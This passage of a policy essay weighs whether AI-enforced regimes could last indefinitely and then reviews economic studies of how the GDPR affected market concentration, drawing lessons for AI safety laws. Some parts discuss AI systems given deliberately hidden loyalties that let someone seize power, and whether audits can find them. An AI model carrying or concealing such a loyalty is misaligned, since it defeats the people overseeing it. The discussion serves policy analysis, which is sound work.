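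The weakest part of the argument at present seems to be its assumption that whoever holds power has no rivals. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and advanced AI, and neither is close to ruling the other. Rivals also make it harder to keep AI systems faithful. A world government could stop technological progress to protect its AI from change, but a country that tried this would fall behind its competitors.

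MacAskill gives several ways rivalry might end or stop mattering. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into overwhelming superiority. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he adds that the first country to exploit the solar system's resources could gain a billion times the energy Earth receives from the sun, and outgrow everyone else without a war. Both possibilities depend on technology that doesn't exist. Alternatively, defense might become so much easier than attack that each power could hold its territory indefinitely. This has a partial precedent in North Korea, where one family has ruled since 1948 beside a much richer and freer rival.

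Rulers might also change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of the people who control it. Some regimes have changed from within, which gives some grounds for hope. MacAskill is pessimistic, partly because ruthless and sadistic people are more likely than others to become dictators, and partly because a world dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument. He also thinks people may one day be able to alter their own minds so that they can't lose a belief, and that a fanatic might choose to do so.

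In MacAskill's most disturbing scenario, rulers design the preferences of their subjects. Most minds in the future may be artificial, and a regime that chose what they wanted could make them approve of it. The regime would then need little surveillance, because hardly anyone would want to resist. People who are badly treated usually want the treatment to stop, a protection that critics of surveillance rarely have to discuss. This scenario would remove that protection, though it is far more speculative than an automated army.

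### Testing a claim about forever

Nobody can observe that a regime is permanent. If a regime has survived for *n* years, we can infer from that alone, with 95% confidence, only that its yearly risk of falling was below about 3/*n*. After 50 years, the risk could still be as high as 6%. It would take 30,000 years to establish in this way that the risk was below 0.01%.

The fall of past regimes doesn't rule out a permanent one either. Djuve and colleagues open their paper with "All political regimes eventually die", but every regime they studied depended on human soldiers and officials. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. The comparison shows that long instability can end in stability, but it gives no reason to think that politics has a permanent state to settle into.

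*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly concludes that a society's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that it never will. The same reasoning supports the paper's point that concentrated power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. If a company earned half the world's income but obeyed the courts, it would be enormously powerful, yet people could still correct it. To show that concentrated power would be permanent, a researcher would have to explain why elections, courts, strikes, mutinies, revolts, foreign pressure and a change of heart among those in power would all keep failing.

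Researchers can already test some parts of that explanation. They can check whether AI systems keep the same goals over long periods of work, and whether auditors can find deliberately hidden loyalties. The Chinese evidence that facial recognition reduced unrest already bears on the part about revolts. None of these tests would show whether rivals would survive or whether rulers would relent.

Even someone unsure about permanence can have reason to worry. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI would reduce a regime's yearly risk of falling to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it would leave the risk at 2%. The regime then has about a 9% chance of lasting a thousand years, nearly all of it from the less likely case.

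### A difference in kind or in degree

Most of the individual steps toward lock-in differ from older dangers only in degree. Rulers have always watched their opponents, rewarded loyal soldiers and tried to choose their successors. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that AI extends existing authoritarian practices and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. A regime's yearly risk of collapse could also fall gradually, without any moment at which the regime became permanent.

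The difference in kind is whether the remedy remains available. Zuboff's ban on extraction requires lawmakers who can pass it and officials who will enforce it against a rich company. The company may lobby the lawmakers and mislead the public, but it doesn't command the police. A regime with loyal AI in place of police, soldiers and clerks would control the means of enforcing any law against it. Finnveden and colleagues describe how people could lose the power to correct a wrong, whereas the older critics feared that people would fail to use it.

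This adds to the older critique, but the case for a million-year regime depends on three things that nobody has shown: that AI can be made reliably loyal, that one power can overcome or shut out all the others, and that its rulers will never relent. A regime with a half-life of 690 years could survive occasional faults and a few weak rivals. It would not be an existential catastrophe in the strict sense, because humanity could recover afterward. But it would have a 90% chance of outliving almost everyone alive when it began, so for them prevention would be the only remedy likely to work.

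## What European data-protection law did to market concentration, and what follows for AI rules

Prevention depends on laws working as intended, but a law aimed at powerful companies can end up helping them. The best-studied example in this field is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what organizations may do with personal data. Economists have found that Google strengthened its position relative to smaller rivals just after the law took effect on May 25, 2018.

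### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to almost any organization that handles personal data about people in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. Personal data includes names and addresses, as well as the identifiers in cookies, the small files websites store in a browser to recognize it later. An organization needs a legal reason to use such data. For online tracking, regulators have mostly insisted on consent, which people must give actively after learning what the data is for and which companies will get it. Organizations must also collect no more data than they need, keep it secure, report serious leaks, and in many cases correct or delete a person's data on request.

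*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes the GDPR as an extension and refinement of EU rules from 1995. The penalties changed more. The highest fines under the old national laws ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, while the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

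The law could benefit large companies in three ways. First, some of the costs of complying are fixed. A privacy lawyer who costs €100,000 a year takes up 10% of revenue at an app maker with sales of €1 million, but 0.001% at a company with sales of €10 billion. Second, large companies may find it easier to get consent, because people know them and can agree once to a range of services. Third, the law makes it riskier to share data with another company, since a website can be liable for what its partners do with visitors' data. Hoofnagle and colleagues expect this to encourage companies to keep their use of data in-house, which is easiest for a company that already owns a search engine, a video site and an advertising exchange.

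### How economists measure concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. If three firms have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. If the smallest firm leaves and the other two absorb its share in proportion to their size, they end up with 62.5% and 37.5%, and the index rises to about 5,300.

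The index depends only on firms' market shares, so it would be the same if the whole market had shrunk by 30% in the meantime, even though both survivors would be selling less than before. A privacy law can therefore reduce tracking and increase concentration at the same time.

### What websites did

A news site typically loads code from a dozen or more outside companies, or vendors, that sell its ads, count its visitors or supply its videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. They scanned the sites once just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by early December 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France.

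| Change since just before the GDPR | After one week | At the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | −15% | About zero |
| Advertising vendors per site | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration index, all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Concentration index, advertising | +25% | +6% |

Websites mostly kept the biggest vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, the concentration index fell by 6%.

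The 17% increase took the index only from 146 to 171. These scores are low because sites use many vendors. Google's advertising platform was on 78% of the sites but made up only about 15% of their connections to advertising vendors. The index also counts connections, not money, so it doesn't reflect that Google and Facebook together took 56% of the world's spending on digital advertising. The study is therefore good evidence about which vendors websites preferred when they cut back, but much weaker evidence about how much power Google gained.

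In the study, the concentration index rose by about 25 points both at sites with a cookie-notice or consent tool and at sites without one, which suggests that websites favored the large vendors and visitors' choices had little to do with it. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by 6% among the others. Both results fit the idea that websites feared liability and trusted large vendors to protect them from it.

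Johnson and colleagues had no proper comparison group, because many sites outside Europe also changed their practices. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, partly made up for this by tracking sites for longer. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR to six months after it, so they could account for existing trends. They also checked piracy sites, which pay little attention to such laws, and found no significant change.

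Peukert and colleagues found that concentration rose much less, by 1.7%. Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%, even though its services lost connections overall. It gained 1.4 points in visitor analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video and audio players. The two studies defined market shares differently. Peukert and colleagues also viewed the websites from California, so they may have missed changes that only European visitors saw. Both studies found that Google did better than its rivals, though neither found anything close to a takeover of the market.

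### Travelers, apps, investors and cloud storage

Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, used data from a company that places ads on travel websites around the world to compare major European countries with countries that the GDPR did not cover. In Europe the company saw 12.5% fewer cookies because some visitors refused tracking, but the visitors it could still see were 8% easier to track over time.

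The second result arose because some people who had protected themselves by deleting their cookies refused tracking instead after the GDPR. Deleting cookies had made them look like a new person on every visit. Suppose that 60 of 100 cookies return the next week, and that 12 of the other 40 belong to people who always delete them. If those 12 people refuse tracking instead, 60 of the remaining 88 cookies return, which raises the share from 60% to 68% though nobody else has changed their behavior. After the GDPR, advertisers bid more for the visitors who could still be tracked, and the company's loss of revenue was too small to distinguish from zero. Viljoen worried that people who share data expose those who refuse, but here the people who refused made it easier to follow those who agreed.

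The effects on apps look much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the decline was not limited to apps that few people would have used. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

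That estimate depends on the GDPR having caused the fall, which is hard to establish because almost every app developer had reason to follow the law. Few unaffected apps were left for comparison, so other changes in the app store could explain part of the fall. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had built. The survey shows that the law drove some apps away, but not whether the law accounts for the full 47% fall. It also missed developers who had left the business.

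Fewer start-ups would mean fewer future rivals for Google. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, they found 17.6% fewer deals in the EU relative to the United States, and 39.6% less money per deal. Their paper came out six months after the GDPR took effect, so these figures describe investors' first reaction. The later journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, added a comparison with the rest of the world and again found a decline. It was largest for newer companies, those that worked with data and those that sold to consumers.

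Much of the investment response came from outside the EU. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2014 to 2019 and found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR and turned to companies closer to home. Joint investments led by European investors made up for part of the loss.

Most of these studies cover technology companies, but the GDPR also applies to factories and hotels. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had kept pace with the American firms. The economists calculate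 that the law had the same effect as a 22% increase in the cost of data. Because data is a small part of most firms' costs, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry.

The cost of data rose less for larger firms. This is some of the best evidence that the GDPR favors larger firms, because the study has a comparison group and covers several years. But the study excludes multinational companies, so it provides no direct evidence about Google or Microsoft.

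### What faded and what enforcement changed

The overall rise in concentration that Johnson and colleagues found had disappeared by the end of 2018. Among the four largest kinds of vendor, only advertising, which regulators had criticized most, remained more concentrated. Some much smaller kinds did too. The overall rise may have disappeared because websites noticed that nobody was punishing them. EU regulators fined no websites over their vendors that year, and 21 of 30 national data-protection authorities later reported that they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed.

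In December 2020 the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. In January 2022 it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million, because their sites made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Google soon added a "Reject all" button for European users. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) reconstructs old consent banners from archived web pages and finds a general trend toward more privacy over six years.

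But stricter enforcement could revive the problem that faded in 2018. If websites turned to Google because they feared being fined, they might do so again if fines became more likely. Smaller vendors may also have since learned to comply and no longer look risky. Both studies of websites stop in 2018, so they can't show whether this would happen. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on tracking, concludes that persistent tracking has decreased in the EU while American sites still track people much more heavily. It describes the tracking industry's structure as largely unchanged and says the GDPR may have made online advertising more concentrated.

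The law improved privacy, though incompletely. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in cookies from outside companies, even on websites outside Europe that the law did not cover. Apps asked for less personal information after 2018, though part of that decline had started earlier. European firms now hold less data that a thief could steal or a worse owner could buy, which is what Véliz wanted. But in 2018 many sites contacted outside vendors before visitors had consented.

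Economists have no accepted way to put a monetary value on this privacy, so the cost estimates alone can't show whether the GDPR was worthwhile. A lasting fall in tracking would easily justify an increase of 0.3 points in Google's share, but it would be much harder to justify losing a third of the benefits of apps, if that estimate is right.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies could more easily train AI on personal data without asking for consent, by relying on what the GDPR calls their "legitimate interests". Data would no longer count as personal for a company that could not itself connect it to a person. The package would also make cookies easier to refuse and postpone some duties under the EU's AI Act.

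The Omnibus was still a proposal in February 2026, when *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) quoted one critic, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who warned that the Omnibus would release unsafe AI systems in Europe. The European Parliament and the member governments have to agree on a text before any of it can become law.

Loosening the GDPR would not necessarily help small companies either. A start-up would save money on lawyers, but a company that holds the posts and photographs of a billion people would gain much more from permission to train AI on that data.

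### AI laws that exempt small developers

The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms. Jiménez Hernández, an economist who worked on the cloud study, points out that the law has no minimum firm size, although it relaxes some record-keeping for organizations with fewer than 250 employees. American states have taken a different approach to advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

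New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to The Paypers (November 2026), these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

These thresholds mostly remove the problem of fixed costs. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer just above the revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on it, and one with revenue of $10 million would spend nothing. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company that used its strongest model only for internal research might earn almost nothing. California partly allows for this by requiring developers above the computing threshold to report serious incidents, whatever their revenue. A developer that built an equally capable model with too little computing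 to reach that threshold would still not have to report them.

The penalties differ too. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while under the GDPR a company with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $400 million. The American approach is safer for a company that makes an honest mistake, but $1 million will hardly deter a leading AI company. The European approach can also have odd effects. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than websites with mostly European visitors. They suspect this was because even a few European visitors expose a website to fines based on its worldwide revenue.

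### Could safety rules entrench the leading AI companies?

Exempting small developers may not be enough to protect them. The websites in 2018 dropped small vendors to reduce their own legal risk, and they might have done the same if the vendors had been exempt. Similarly, if a law made hospitals liable for mistakes by the AI they use, a cautious hospital would probably choose a supplier with a published safety framework and a large legal department over a start-up that the law had excused from writing a framework. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by making the developer liable instead, or by offering small developers an inexpensive way to prove that their systems are safe.

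Limits on sharing models could matter even more. If a government banned companies from releasing strong models for anyone to download, small companies would have to rent AI from the few that could build it. The ban might be justified if the models could help someone make a weapon, but it would strengthen the companies that Forethought already worries about. A licensing system would have a similar effect if the leading companies helped write its conditions, as Gebru fears.

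The rules in California and New York are much milder, and AI was concentrated before either state acted. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, attributes that concentration to the cost of chips, data centers, electricity and skilled staff, which favors companies that can pay for huge projects or reserve equipment years ahead. Writing a safety framework is cheap by comparison. So the GDPR's history is a weak argument against current AI safety laws, but a stronger one against rules that would make customers afraid to buy from anyone but the market leaders. Direct evidence will take time, because SB 53 is less than a year old and the RAISE Act has not taken effect.

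### Data rights against a company that needs no user data

If all Europeans refused tracking, Meta's advertising would lose much of its value, but a company that sells programming agents to banks would be barely affected. Someone could make that company delete an old conversation, but its model would program just as well afterward.

The GDPR still binds such a company whenever it handles personal data. It also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. Hoofnagle and colleagues think this right encourages companies to keep people involved in decisions. That protects a human role in the economy, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues want, although they think competition will push people out.

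This protection covers only decisions about individuals. It doesn't prevent a bank from giving its programmers' work to AI, or a laboratory from letting AI choose its experiments. The GDPR also leaves national security to the member states, so it would do little to stop a leader from building an automated army.

### Remedies side by side

Some researchers hope to use data to limit AI power directly. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. The people who produce it, such as journalists and scientists, then struggle to earn a living from it. A company with enough computing power can gather what they produce and keep most of the value. In the extreme case, which Vincent and colleagues call a "capital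 singularity", money, information and market power end up with very few actors, or only one.

Vincent and colleagues want producers to form organizations that negotiate with AI companies over payment and over how the companies may use the resulting models. A journalists' guild, for example, might license its members' archives on condition that nobody uses the models for surveillance. Governments would have to make clear that this is legal, because competition law often forbids sellers to agree on terms together. Vincent and colleagues doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, given the AI companies' political influence. They also doubt that freely available models would be enough, since the best models may stay ahead of them and using any model takes money.

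Group bargaining addresses a problem Viljoen identified, which is that one person's refusal hardly changes what a company can learn. Its weakness is that AI companies have already copied much of what people have written, and can partly replace new human data with synthetic data and automated practice. Vincent and colleagues reply that good models will need a constant supply of new human work. Their argument is more convincing for news and scientific results than for programming, where a computer can check the answers.

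Interoperability, which Doctorow favors, lets people leave one service for another without losing what they need. Marciniak applies the idea to AI. A business that has fitted its files, security and staff training to one AI provider will find it expensive to move, and common standards would reduce that cost. But Marciniak notes that several competing models may run on the same company's cloud, so customers could change models without becoming less dependent on that company.

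| Remedy | Main danger it addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Abolishing secret data extraction | Companies and governments that watch and steer people | AI that replaces workers, officials or soldiers |
| Interoperability | Companies that trap their customers | Surveillance by several competing companies |
| Collective bargaining over data | AI companies that keep most of the value of other people's work | Models that need little new human data |
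| Audits for hidden loyalties | A coup by someone whom AI systems secretly serve | Leaders whom AI systems openly obey |
| Shared access to strong models | One group having the only strong AI | Criminal misuse and the gradual replacement of people |

Several of these remedies conflict. Zuboff wants to outlaw the secret extraction of behavioral data, while Vincent and colleagues want people to negotiate over how their information is used, including records of their chatbot conversations. Both could accept an open agreement between a newspaper and an AI company. But their remedies conflict over records of behavior, because an organization that earns money for its members by licensing their data has a reason to collect more of it.

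Collective bargaining could also protect the leading companies from competition. If a guild charged $50 million for its archive, OpenAI could pay but most start-ups could not. The leaders would also keep whatever they had learned from material they copied before anyone charged for it. A guild could make its archive affordable to start-ups by charging each company a share of its revenue.

Interoperability conflicts with privacy. If a woman leaves Facebook but still wants to exchange messages with her friends there, Facebook has to send their messages to another company. Under the GDPR, both companies would have to protect the data, and Facebook could cite her friends' privacy as a reason to refuse. Lawmakers could allow the transfer only for delivering messages, but someone would have to check that the second company didn't use the messages for anything else.

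Two remedies that safety researchers propose, audits and shared access, can conflict. Audits work best when developers keep control of their models, but the most complete form of shared access would let anyone download them. An auditor can test a company's model before an army buys it. Once people can download and retrain the model, an auditor can't inspect every copy, and any copy could have a new hidden loyalty. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), but requiring an audit doesn't ensure that it will find a loyalty someone has deliberately hidden.

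A more limited form of sharing would avoid much of this conflict. Developers could keep their models on their own computers and give courts, legislatures and auditors access to systems as strong as those the government and the companies use. This would also help with Forethought's worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the companies they check. The developer could still cut off access during a crisis, unless the auditors had a legal right to it and a second supplier.
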